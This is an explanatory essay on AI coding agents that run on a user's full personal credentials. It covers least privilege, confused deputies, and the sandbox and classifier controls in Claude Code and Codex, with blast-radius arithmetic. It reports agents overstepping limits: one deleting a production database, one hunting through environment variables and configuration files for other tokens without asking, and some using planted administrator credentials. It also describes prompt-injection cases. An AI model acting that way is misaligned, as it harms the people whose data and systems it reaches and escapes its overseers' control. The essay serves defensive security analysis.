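# AI agents that run on a user's full personal credentials, and the trust mismatch this creates

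## Background: what a service trusts when it accepts a credential

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by running commands on a computer or calling an online service. Coding agents, which write and repair software, commonly use the logins, keys and tokens of the person who started them. Online services then give the agent the same access as that person, and usually cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

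Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent needs to read some source files, edit one or two of them and rerun the test. But the developer also maintains the production database that the company's customers depend on, and the key to it is in a file on the same laptop. The harness, the program around the model, runs the model's commands and supplies its tools. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) describes a coding harness as a process that can open shells, rewrite files and make network connections under the operator's identity. So the agent can read the key, connect to the database and delete it, because the developer can. In a similar case in April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task found a token with enough permissions and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, in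 nine seconds (Auth0, *AI Agents Are Not Users*, 2026).

The agent's mandate is what the developer and the company authorised, here the repair of one test. Its effective authority is what it can in fact cause, which depends on the credentials and tools within its reach, its network connections and which controls are actually enforced. The database is within the agent's effective authority but outside its mandate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction when it warns that a valid credential may open a system to an agent "without authorizing everything it might do there".

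### Credentials, scopes and injected instructions

A credential is anything that proves to a service who is calling, such as a password, a key, a token or a logged-in browser session. A service that receives one needs both authentication, which establishes who the caller is, and authorisation, which determines whether that caller may do what it has asked to do. People often conflate the two, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates them because they fail in different ways. A service may identify exactly which agent sent a request and still have no evidence that the person behind the agent delegated that action.

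Many credentials are bearer tokens, which are strings of characters that work for whoever holds them. A copy works as well as the original. The service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, then looks up the account it belongs to. This check does not identify which program sent the request or who decided to send it.

A token can also carry limits, called its scope, on which resources it opens, for which operations, and for how long. Scopes can be very narrow. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a grant that lets one agent, for one task, read three named tables for the next ten minutes. Usually, though, scopes are much broader than what the user wants done. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a user who decides to send a particular summary to Alice. The credential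 records only that the holder may send mail, and the mail service checks only that the token is valid. Every check passes, but none enforces what the user decided. Full personal credentials are the broadest case, because they are a person's own credentials and carry all the access that person has, with no part of it chosen for a task.

The remaining term is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text and does not reliably tell them apart. Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023, as quoted by Hegelich and colleagues, that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository, and content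 in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent has extensive access to the developer's accounts, though whoever wrote that content may have none.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security had names for much of this long before language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. The one that engineers cite most in discussions of agents is least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason they gave was modest. The principle limits the damage that an accident or an error can do. (Engineers now call everything that one failure can harm its blast radius.)

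The principle covers programs as well as users. A developer may need the production database on some days of the month, but a program that repairs a test never does, so the developer's access shouldn't determine the program's. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the default to be no access, with permission as the exception. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely reverse this, since an installed agent inherits the files, credentials and network access of its surroundings and then starts reading text from strangers.

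Another of the 1975 principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this implies a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. An agent that runs on its user's credentials violates this requirement as plainly as it violates least privilege, though the requirement gets less attention.

A confused deputy is a program that one party causes to misuse authority given to it by another. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file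 to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody extended the compiler's access. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters", carries authority from each, and has no way to specify which authority applies to a given write. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that it applies to any action the program takes without anyone choosing it for that action. Patching the rules did not help much. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both name a file and carry permission to use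 it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and a user without one could not have caused the damage.

The parallel with agents is close, though not exact. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. But Hardy's compiler was given authority by both of the parties it served, while someone who plants instructions in a bug report gives the agent none. An agent running on full personal credentials gets all its authority from the user, even though it may take instructions from several sources. In that respect it also resembles the Trojan horse, which Hardy mentions in passing as the companion problem, where a program runs with the authority of the user who started it, whatever it then does. An agent may also delete a database without anyone deceiving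 it, because it misjudged what the task needed.

### The argument

The case against lending an agent one's full personal credentials has three premises.

1. Services, and the organisations that configure them, size a person's access on assumptions about that person's judgement, pace and accountability.
2. An agent does not share these properties. Text that it reads can steer it, and it acts faster than anyone checks.
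3. The credential does not reveal whether the person or the agent is acting.

Therefore the access that the service grants rests on assumptions that no longer hold.

Few administrators would say they were relying on human judgement and pace when they granted access. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, writes that organisations granted people whatever their role might ever need because working out access task by task was infeasible. Silverlock adds that the owners of access policies may grant too much access to avoid support tickets. Judgement and pace better explain why generous access was tolerable than why it was granted. An employee with too much access mostly doesn't use the excess, asks when a request looks odd, can only do so much in an afternoon, and could lose their job for misusing that access.

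Some of the people who built these systems now say the same. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work at Google, discuss BeyondCorp, the access model that Google introduced in 2014 and much of the industry followed. BeyondCorp assumed that the parties seeking access are human and act at human speed, and Valente and Zalewski no longer consider those assumptions sufficient. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) extends the point to current identity and access systems in general, which their designers built for people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. Google, Cloudflare and OpenAI all have products or designs to promote, which is a reason to discount their alarm a little, though less so when a company admits the limits of its own earlier model.

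*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) argues that scripts and scheduled jobs, which have run with powerful credentials for decades, earned that access by being deterministic, so their operators could know in advance what they would do. An agent's next step depends on how a model interprets the situation, and adversarial text in the data can change that interpretation. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a case where invoice processing reveals that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee sees that renewal is a new commitment and escalates. Conventional software stops because renewal is outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing would help get the invoices processed and attempt the payment, and the payment system may permit both the vendor and the amount.

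Silverlock points out that an agent with access to both a database and the open internet can copy out a whole table before monitoring designed around human habits has gathered enough data to react. Valente and Zalewski describe infrastructure strained by having to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second, but that figure reflects a company of Google's size, and a single developer's laptop produces far fewer. The nine seconds at PocketOS are probably a better illustration of pace, since a single command was enough.

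People fall for planted text too, as phishing shows, so part of the difference between people and agents is a matter of degree. But a deceived employee still works slowly enough that a colleague may notice, and the employee may also become suspicious after several strange requests.

Even if the developer who chose to run an agent is responsible for it, the service still loses some of the restraint that responsibility places on an employee. An employee knows before acting that they will have to answer for any damage, whereas the person who has to answer for an agent may not learn what it did until it is over. OpenAI holds that the person or organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, but *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) finds that accountability is spread over the agent's developers, the deploying organisation, the prompt and the permissions that made the harm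 possible.

The premise about credentials is the least controversial of the three. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) holds that an agent's actions under a person's credential are indistinguishable from the person's own in the logs of every system that receives the agent's requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, makes the safer claim that this is often true. South calls the practice impersonation and wants to replace it with delegation, in which the agent acts for the user but remains visible as a separate party.

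The argument depends on the premise that the credential does not show when an agent is calling. If the credential showed this, the service could offer the agent less access than it offers the person, and a grant sized for a human would do no harm to anyone who noticed the difference. Without that information, the service has no occasion to resize the grant. This establishes only that the original grounds for the access no longer hold. Determining how often harm follows would require evidence from actual deployments.

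"Trust mismatch" here means the gap between the person a service treats as deciding and the agent that is deciding. It is not an established technical term, though writers on the subject have coined several related ones. Noyan uses "task-context mismatch" for the standing permissions an agent has beyond what its current task needs, which leaves out who is deciding. Wei and Xiong describe seven "fractures" between the assumptions of classical access control and the facts about agents.

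### Identifying the agent and limiting its access

Whether a service can identify an agent and whether anything limits the agent's access to what the task requires are separate questions, but discussions often conflate them. Official and industry documents tend to mention the two together. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and the first two of OpenAI's five principles are that agents should be identifiable actors and that their authority should fit the task. This pairing can easily give readers the impression that one measure achieves both.

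Identifying an agent separately from its user and limiting its permissions are different measures, and some common arrangements achieve only one of them. An agent with its own service account, which is an account that belongs to a piece of software, appears in the logs under its own name, but Silverlock notes that such accounts often have long-lived keys and broad scopes. A guide by AuthZed, a company that sells authorisation software, describes the reverse arrangement, in which the agent runs as its user with a subset of the user's permissions.

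| | Access limited to the task | Access wider than the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Service can identify the agent** | A short-lived credential that names the agent, the person and the task, as Silverlock proposes | A service account with broad scopes |
| **Service cannot identify the agent** | The user's identity with a task-sized subset of the user's permissions, a strict form of the arrangement AuthZed describes | Full personal credentials |

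In the failing test example, a broad service account would let the company see at once that the agent had deleted the database, but it would not prevent the deletion. With a credential limited to the one repository, the agent could not have touched the database, but any damage it did to the repository would be logged under the developer's name. Full personal credentials have both problems, because the agent can delete the database and the deletion will be logged as the developer's.

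## How a coding agent comes to hold its user's access

In the failing test example, the repair requires access to one code repository for about an hour. The developer, Dana, has credentials that give access to much more, and each lasts 90 days.

| Resource | What the task needs | What Dana's credentials allow | Where the credential is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | One repository | 40 repositories | A token that the code host's command-line program saved when she logged in |
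| Production database | Nothing | Reading, changing and deleting customer data | An address with the password in it, in a settings file and in an environment variable |
| Package registry, from which other developers download the company's software | Nothing | Publishing new versions | A token in a configuration file in her home directory |

Dana opens a terminal, starts the agent and types her request. She never gives the agent any of these credentials. It gets her access because of where it runs. This happens in several steps, and a control that works at one step may not work at the next.

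Two major coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have different default restrictions. Both have approval prompts, in which the harness asks the user before taking an action, and a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a local machine runs in a sandbox with network access off, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and Anthropic relies more on reviewing actions before they run.

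A second model, rather than the user, now usually reviews a coding agent's actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes auto mode, in which this model, called the classifier, blocks actions it labels unsafe. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode. Users can still choose Manual mode, in which most commands need their approval, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93% of these approval prompts.

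### The user's account

When Dana starts the harness, the operating system runs it as a process under her user account. The operating system controls which files a process can open mainly based on the account it runs under. So the harness, and by default every command it starts, can open whatever Dana can open.

This problem was familiar before coding agents. *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023) states the general rule that a program on a user's machine cannot protect a secret from an attacker on the same machine. A browser may encrypt the passwords it stores, for example, but malware in the user's account can decrypt them with the user's own key. Claude Code's own login has the same weakness. On Linux, it is stored in a file whose permissions prevent the machine's other ordinary users from reading it. Those permissions alone do not prevent a command that the agent runs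 from reading the file, because the command runs under the user's own account.

Neither product runs the agent under a separate account by default. A sandbox restricts some of what the agent can do with the user's account, but it may not cover everything the harness does. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in tools that read and edit files follow separate permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Linux subsystem.

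### Environment variables

A new process normally also receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named text settings that programs read. Developers often put keys there to keep them out of the source code. Dana's terminal has a variable named DATABASE_URL that contains the production database's address, including the password. The harness therefore has the password as soon as it starts, and may pass it to any test or script it runs.

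By default, Codex passes on the whole environment except variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, according to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, a practitioner's guide from April (Vaughan, 2026). Some developers find this too strict, because tools that need a variable such as GITHUB_TOKEN then fail with an unexplained authentication error. The filter checks only names, so it would let Dana's DATABASE_URL through. Claude Code's sandbox removes only variables the user has listed, though a separate setting strips credentials from everything the harness starts.

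An approval prompt is little help at this step. It may show Dana that the agent is about to run the test suite, but she would have to remember that the test suite also receives her database password.

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested this kind of exposure in a small experiment. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tools for files, shell commands, network requests and automated build pipelines, and left secrets in environment variables it could read. Without added protection, the agent acted outside its task in all ten runs of that scenario. Goel designed the scenario to bring out the problem, so the result is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary work, but it shows that an agent can get at such secrets without exploiting a software flaw.

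### Files on disk

Developers' machines accumulate credentials. Zeltser, in *Securing API Keys on Your Workstation*, lists .env files (plain-text settings files usually kept in a project's folder), the saved history of typed commands, and the logins that command-line programs store. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, similarly lists what coding agents inherit: a key for remote logins, a personal token for GitHub, a cloud profile and a package-registry token in a configuration file.

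The default sandboxes restrict writing more than reading. The workspace profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets Codex write inside the project and in temporary directories. OpenAI leaves it to users to block reads of secret files, which implies that commands can otherwise read them. Claude Code's sandbox, once turned on, also limits writing to the project and a temporary directory, but lets commands read nearly the whole computer. Anthropic warns that this includes credential files, and that the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

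With the sandbox off, how Claude Code handles file reads depends on the mode. In auto mode, most file reads skip the classifier. The first time a built-in file tool reaches outside the project, Claude Code asks Dana whether to allow it, and if she chooses to keep allowing such reads, it does not ask again. In Manual mode, it asks before its file tools go outside the project, but that boundary does not apply to shell commands. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's guide for its own users, warns that an approved command can reach authentication keys. A script Dana approved could read her registry token without the file's name appearing in the prompt.

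Auto mode's rules are stricter about showing a credential than about using one. By default, the classifier blocks commands that print a live credential into the transcript or a file, but it lets the agent read a project's .env file and send the credentials in it to the matching service. The agent needs this exception for tasks such as testing a payment feature, which requires logging in to the payment provider. In Dana's project, the .env file also contains the production database password. The classifier has rules against production migrations and against deleting things the agent did not create, so it may well stop a harmful command. But because the agent already has the password, the database's protection depends on a model's judgement of each command.

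Codex's network setting probably protects Dana more than its file rules do, because a command that reads her database password still needs a connection to use it. In the default workspace mode, the network is off unless the user enables it, so a command inside the sandbox can read the password but can't connect to the database. Under the on-request policy that OpenAI describes, Codex asks the user, or a reviewing agent if she has assigned one, before it goes beyond the sandbox. If Dana hasn't assigned one, she would at least see a request for network access during a task that shouldn't need it.

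### Logins that command-line tools reuse

Often the agent can use a credential without the model seeing it. Dana logged in to her code host weeks ago, and its command-line program saved a token. When the agent runs the same program, the program loads the token and attaches it to the request.

UiPath sells software that automates business processes, and coding agents reach a customer's UiPath account through a command-line program called uip. According to UiPath's *Governance and trust*, the agent has no access of its own and acts as whichever identity uip is signed in as. No separate setting gives the agent less access than that identity has.

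There are two ways to sign in. Interactive login opens the user's browser and goes through the organisation's normal checks, including any second authentication factor. The agent then works in that session with all of the user's roles and folder assignments. The second factor confirms that Dana was present when she logged in, but the agent can keep using the session after she has left her desk. The other way is to register a separate application with its own secret, and an administrator grants that application only selected scopes and folder roles.

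UiPath recommends a dedicated account with minimal permissions. That account could belong to the separate application or be a second user account that logs in through the browser as usual. UiPath is concerned with how much permission the account has.

An agent may also run under an identity that its user did not consciously choose. If the relevant settings are on, uip first tries a session from the UiPath Robot, a program on the same machine that runs automations, and then a token from the environment variables. Next it looks for credentials saved by an earlier login. If it finds none, it uses whatever account the Robot is signed in with. A user can prevent this fallback by naming a profile, in which case uip reports that nobody is logged in. UiPath advises anyone reviewing an agent's access to run the command that shows which source uip used.

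One login can also give an agent access to other credentials, since companies often store passwords and keys in a cloud service. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a plugin that blocks agents from fetching secret values through the AWS command line. Without the plugin or some other restriction, an agent running on a developer's AWS login could request any secret the developer is allowed to read.

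Sandboxes only partly restrict an agent's use of saved logins. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, its list of permitted network hosts starts empty, and either the user or the classifier has to approve each new one. But the filter checks only the hostname. Dana's 40 repositories are all on the same host, so approving access to one lets the agent reach them all. The sandbox restricts access to the production database more effectively, because most database programs cannot use its network proxy and fail to connect.

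On macOS, GitHub's command-line program and Google's cloud program may fail inside the sandbox, which gives users a reason to loosen it. Anthropic suggests adding them to a list of excluded commands, after which each runs "with your full access and its stored credentials". Users are therefore likely to take programs that hold saved logins out of the sandbox. Excluded commands still go through the normal permission checks. In auto mode, those checks allow the agent to push changes to most branches of the repository it is working in, including the main one, unless the content breaks another rule or the code host's branch protection blocks the push.

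### Tool servers and browser sessions

Harnesses can also connect to tool servers, which are programs that let an agent do more, such as search an issue tracker or query a database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for these connections. A server that reaches an outside service usually needs a credential for that service, which the user often supplies in a configuration file.

A repository can include a list of MCP servers, and in an ordinary interactive session Claude Code asks the user before starting them. Approving a server lets it run but does not narrow the credential it uses. Local servers run outside the sandbox. Anthropic checks the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security.

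An agent that operates Dana's browser can also act on sites where she is already signed in. When Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application. In Chrome, auto mode's default rules block actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another site. Neither control reduces the permissions of Dana's session on a site.

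### The first request and the search for more access

Dana's agent now runs the code host's program to read the bug report about the failing test. The program attaches her saved token, so the code host responds as if Dana had sent the request herself. The request concerns one repository, but the token covers 40 and will keep working long after the hour-long task ends.

Most of Dana's access is still unused at this point, and it may stay unused unless the agent runs into an obstacle. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In March 2026, Polencic described an agent that looked for stored Google credentials because a tool lacked a command. An agent that finds a working token in a file may have no indication of which task the token was for.

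Keeping the token off the machine prevents theft but does not by itself reduce access. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's GitHub credential stays on Anthropic's servers. The agent's virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session, and a proxy (a simple credential broker) attaches the real one to requests for GitHub. The agent therefore cannot copy Dana's token. The proxy also rejects some operations, such as deleting a branch. However, GitHub still uses the access Dana connected to determine which branches the session may update. If she can bypass a branch protection rule, the rule does not stop the agent's push either.

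### How common the arrangement is

There seems to be no sound published estimate of how many agent deployments run on a person's credentials. It is probably the norm for coding agents on developers' own machines, because a local installation runs under the developer's account by default. Agents that a company hosts centrally may well have their own accounts.

The closest measurements are of MCP servers. Ganesan, who proposes a replacement for today's agent credentials, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application its own token, with a scope and an expiry date, without sharing a password.

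The 53% combines personal access tokens, which carry some or all of one person's access, with API keys, which may belong to a project and permit very little. It therefore does not measure the share of servers that run on full personal credentials. It also counts servers rather than use, so a server that nobody has installed counts as much as a popular one. OAuth does not guarantee narrow access either, since a user can grant an application very broad scopes. The figures are better evidence that the software around agents is mostly built to use long-lived secrets.

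Developers sometimes publish these secrets along with their projects. Ganesan also cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. Both numbers are small compared with the 28.65 million newly leaked secrets the survey counted for 2025. They also exclude keys in private repositories and on laptops like Dana's, which outside surveys can't count but an agent may be able to read just as easily.

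## How far one compromise reaches

Dana's agent needs access to one repository for an hour, but it can reach 40 repositories, a production database and a package registry. To judge how much this matters, we need to know what effects the agent could have and how many of them the task required.

### Mandate and effective authority

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper, gives the most careful definitions of these two quantities. Its title refers to CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a company that develops security technology for coding agents.

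Salomon and colleagues treat a mandate as a record that people assemble from evidence, not as a guess about what the user wanted. The evidence includes the user's instructions, tickets, the policies of the repository and the organisation, and approved exceptions. It may support or contradict any effect the agent might cause, or leave the effect's status unknown. Dana's request supports editing the source file that breaks the test. If company policy forbids changing customer data from a development machine, the evidence contradicts any such change. If the fault turns out to be in a shared library in another repository, the status of an edit there is unknown, because nobody has said whether the agent may make it. They would have a person review that edit before anyone called it a violation.

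An agent's effective authority is what it can in fact cause. This can be wider than the permissions of any single account, because the agent may hold several credentials. It can also be narrower than what its tools' descriptions suggest, because some effects may be reliably blocked. Codex's sandbox, with the network off, puts the production database out of the agent's reach, while Claude Code's classifier leaves it within reach and only makes a harmful command less likely to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities.

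Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, write effective authority as a set of pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource, such as writing to one particular repository. Call this set E, and call the pairs that the mandate supports M. The excess is then everything in E that is not in M:

excess = E \ M

The blast radius is whatever harm someone could do with E, the agent's full set of permissions. Even an agent with only the permissions its task requires has a blast radius, because it could wreck the repository it was asked to repair.

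Excess depends on the task as well as the credential. *SkillScope* (2026), which examines the packaged instructions and code that users add to agents, uses the term "task-conditioned over-privilege" for cases where the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another. If Dana had asked the agent to repair the company's build pipeline, changing the pipeline's settings would be in M, but it is excess when the task is the failing test. Any fixed set of permissions will therefore include excess for some task she might give the agent.

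Both sets are hard to list. Salomon and colleagues concede that effective authority is hard to enumerate when agents discover credentials, call services that call other services, or start other agents. The pairs are also coarse. "Write to this repository" covers both the repair Dana wanted and replacing every file with nonsense, so counting pairs probably understates the excess.

### What enlarges the blast radius

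A credential has a larger blast radius when it gives access to more resources, allows more powerful operations, lasts longer or works from other machines.

In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding agent to GitHub with a classic access token that covers repositories, then asks for a summary of the open issues in one of them. The task needs two read-only tools on one repository, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the user can reach. Unused access is also common outside agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is about agents running on people's credentials, but together they suggest that such an agent will often inherit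 a lot of access its owner never uses.

The breadth of an agent's access is also easy to miss when each system is reviewed separately. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk one integration at a time, while the combination permits actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Dana's job includes both reading customer data and publishing packages, so an agent running on her credentials can publish the customer data.

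Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting operations by strength, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and say that the values are only illustrative. The weights follow the order in which platforms already rank permissions, but the damage does not always follow that order. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran agents on small open models against nine database systems. They compared default access with a least-privilege account built mainly from the vendors' own documentation. The narrower account could not drop whole tables, but on most systems it could still delete rows. In a recount after the main analysis, the narrower account left the loss of original rows almost unchanged on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions requested by an instruction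 planted in the data. Blocking table drops had helped little on these systems because deleting rows could do the same damage. On Valkey and Kafka, the narrower account eliminated the loss of original rows.

Agents do not reliably pick the less privileged tool when they have a choice. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

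How long an agent keeps its access matters during a task as well as after it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes an agent that has to copy a timeout setting from one source file to another. It needs the second file for only a few steps, but usually keeps access to it for the whole run. Santos-Grueiro compared two systems that granted the same access at the same moments, but only one withdrew each grant once its purpose had ended. As expected from the design, that system rejected all ten later attempts to use the old access, while the other permitted all ten. Withdrawing access did not change task success in those tests. Over longer periods, access tends to remain because nobody removes it. Microsoft notes that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

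Finally, a bearer token works from any machine. If planted text gets Dana's agent to send her token to a stranger, the stranger can use it from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it. The sandbox, the approval prompts and the classifier all run on Dana's side, so they do not apply to the stranger's requests. Surapani and colleagues describe proof-of-possession tokens, which work only for a caller that also controls a matching key. These make a copied token much less useful, but they do not help when an attacker steers the agent on Dana's laptop, because the agent's requests carry the right proof.

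### Credentials that lead to other credentials

A credential may give access to something that holds another credential, so whoever has the first may reach resources that its listed permissions don't cover. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorisation in agent systems, describes methods that represent permissions as a graph and count every resource a party can reach through it.

The repository Dana's agent is repairing might contain the settings for the build pipeline, and the pipeline might hold a key to the production database so that it can deploy new versions. An agent that can write to the repository can then change what the pipeline does with that key, so access to one repository may also give it access to the production database. This is why *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that permission to fix a failing test not include write access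 to the pipeline.

Kaya and colleagues provide some evidence on whether agents follow such chains unprompted. They planted an administrator's credential in an ordinary application table and gave the agents least-privilege accounts. Agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials. In most of those cases, the database had already denied the agent a request, and most often the agent used the credential to change a table's structure, which its own account could not do.

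Agents used the credential in only 0.6% of trials, largely because they seldom came across it. When they did see it, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 trials and Gemma-4-12B in four of 34. The one task designed to test this gave no information, because the agents never found the credential in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials they guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the database refused every guess. These models are all small, and the rate may not carry over to stronger ones, which would probably find more credentials but might also be better at recognising which ones to leave alone.

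Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, turn chained reach into a formula. Each service v gets a weight w(v) for the harm its loss would cause, and each point x where a compromise might start gets a probability p(x). The blast radius of a whole system is then

sum over x of [ p(x) × sum of w(v) for every v reachable from x ]

Multiplying each service's weight by the summed probabilities of everything upstream of it, then adding the products, gives the same total. This form of the formula yields the design rule that "high-probability principals should control little descendant weight", where a principal is any account or program that can hold authority. A coding agent that reads bug reports from strangers is presumably a high-probability principal, and running it on full personal credentials puts everything its user can reach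 downstream of it.

### Exposure and expected loss in Dana's case

One simple measure of exposure multiplies the number of resources by the time for which they are open. The task needs one repository for one hour, which is 1 repository-hour. Dana's token opens 40 repositories for 90 days:

40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours

Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar quantity, authority-time, which also weights access by its strength. If the repair needs write access and Dana's token also allows administration, their weights of 3 for write access and 9 for administration would triple the ratio to 259,200. Neither figure includes her database and registry credentials.

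These numbers measure exposure, not actual loss. In a case from Salomon and colleagues, two agents had enough access to drop production tables, but this did no harm because the tables turned out to be disposable. Even a small exposure can lead to disaster, since a disclosure can happen in seconds, as Parkinson and colleagues note.

The factor of 86,400 also mixes two risks, that someone copies the token and that the agent itself goes wrong. Breadth contributes 40 to the factor and lifetime 2,160, so an expiry date may be by far the better remedy against a copied token. But a shorter-lived token would not stop an agent that goes wrong during the hour of the repair from damaging all 40 repositories.

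Expected loss comes closer to what Dana's company cares about. It is the probability of a compromise multiplied by the damage it can reach. The values below are illustrative. Suppose that losing a repository does 1 unit of damage, losing the production database 400, and losing the package registry 100. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over the agent during the task and, if successful, does all the damage within reach.

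| What the agent can reach | Damage | Expected loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One repository | 1 | 0.01 |
| One repository whose pipeline holds the database key | 401 | 4.01 |
| Everything Dana's credentials open | 540 | 5.4 |

To bring the last row down to the one-repository grant's 0.01 only by making the agent harder to fool, the company would have to cut the probability of compromise 540-fold, from one task in 100 to one in 54,000. The ratio would be the same for any starting probability, because it is the damage under one grant divided by the damage under the other.

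Resistance to injection is still worth having because it lowers every row in proportion, and its effect multiplies with that of a narrower grant. But it doesn't help when an agent makes an honest mistake, while a narrower grant limits the damage from both injection and mistakes.

Limiting a token to a single repository is not enough on its own. In the middle row, a chained credential brings back about three quarters of the expected loss.

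The model assumes that a compromise does all the damage it can, though an attacker may want only one thing and a mistaken agent may stop after one deletion. It adds the damages together, though some combinations are worse than the sum of their parts. It also uses the same probability in every row, but an agent with more access probably reads more text from more sources and is a more attractive target, so the true gap may be wider.

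A way to recover data is missing too, and having one can determine whether a loss is permanent. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, with out-of-the-box access, the rate of permanent loss of protected rows ranged from zero in 432 trials on Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. The set-up made recovery on MySQL harder than it might be on a real server. A backup helps only if the agent can't reach it. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a volume that also held backups, and the data was recovered from copies that the hosting provider kept.

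Taipale and Lainio list further limits of their formula. It covers the theft or loss of control of credentials, but not tampering with software suppliers or movement between systems that needs no credential. Their sum can count the same service twice when several compromises happen together, so it gives an upper bound on the expected harm. An exact figure requires knowing how the events depend on each other. Users of the formula have to supply the probabilities, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of these for agents on full personal credentials.

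Dana's company can use this arithmetic to decide which quantity to reduce first, provided the ratio of damages is anywhere near as lopsided as in the example. The company can't use it to work out how much it stands to lose.

### When running as the user is the narrower choice

A defender of personal credentials could argue that this comparison is unfair, because companies seldom choose between giving an agent Dana's access and limiting it to one repository for an hour. The practical alternative is often a shared service account with enough access for every job anyone might give the agent.

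Suppose Dana's company set up such an account with access to 200 repositories, the database, the registry and a personnel database worth 300 units. Using the illustrative values, the reachable damage is 1,000 units. At a 1% chance of compromise, the expected loss is 10 units, compared with 5.4 when the agent runs as Dana.

A shared account also causes a problem that needs no attacker. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state it formally. Let R be the set of permissions, so that (a, b) is in R when a may access b. A confused-deputy failure occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

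(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

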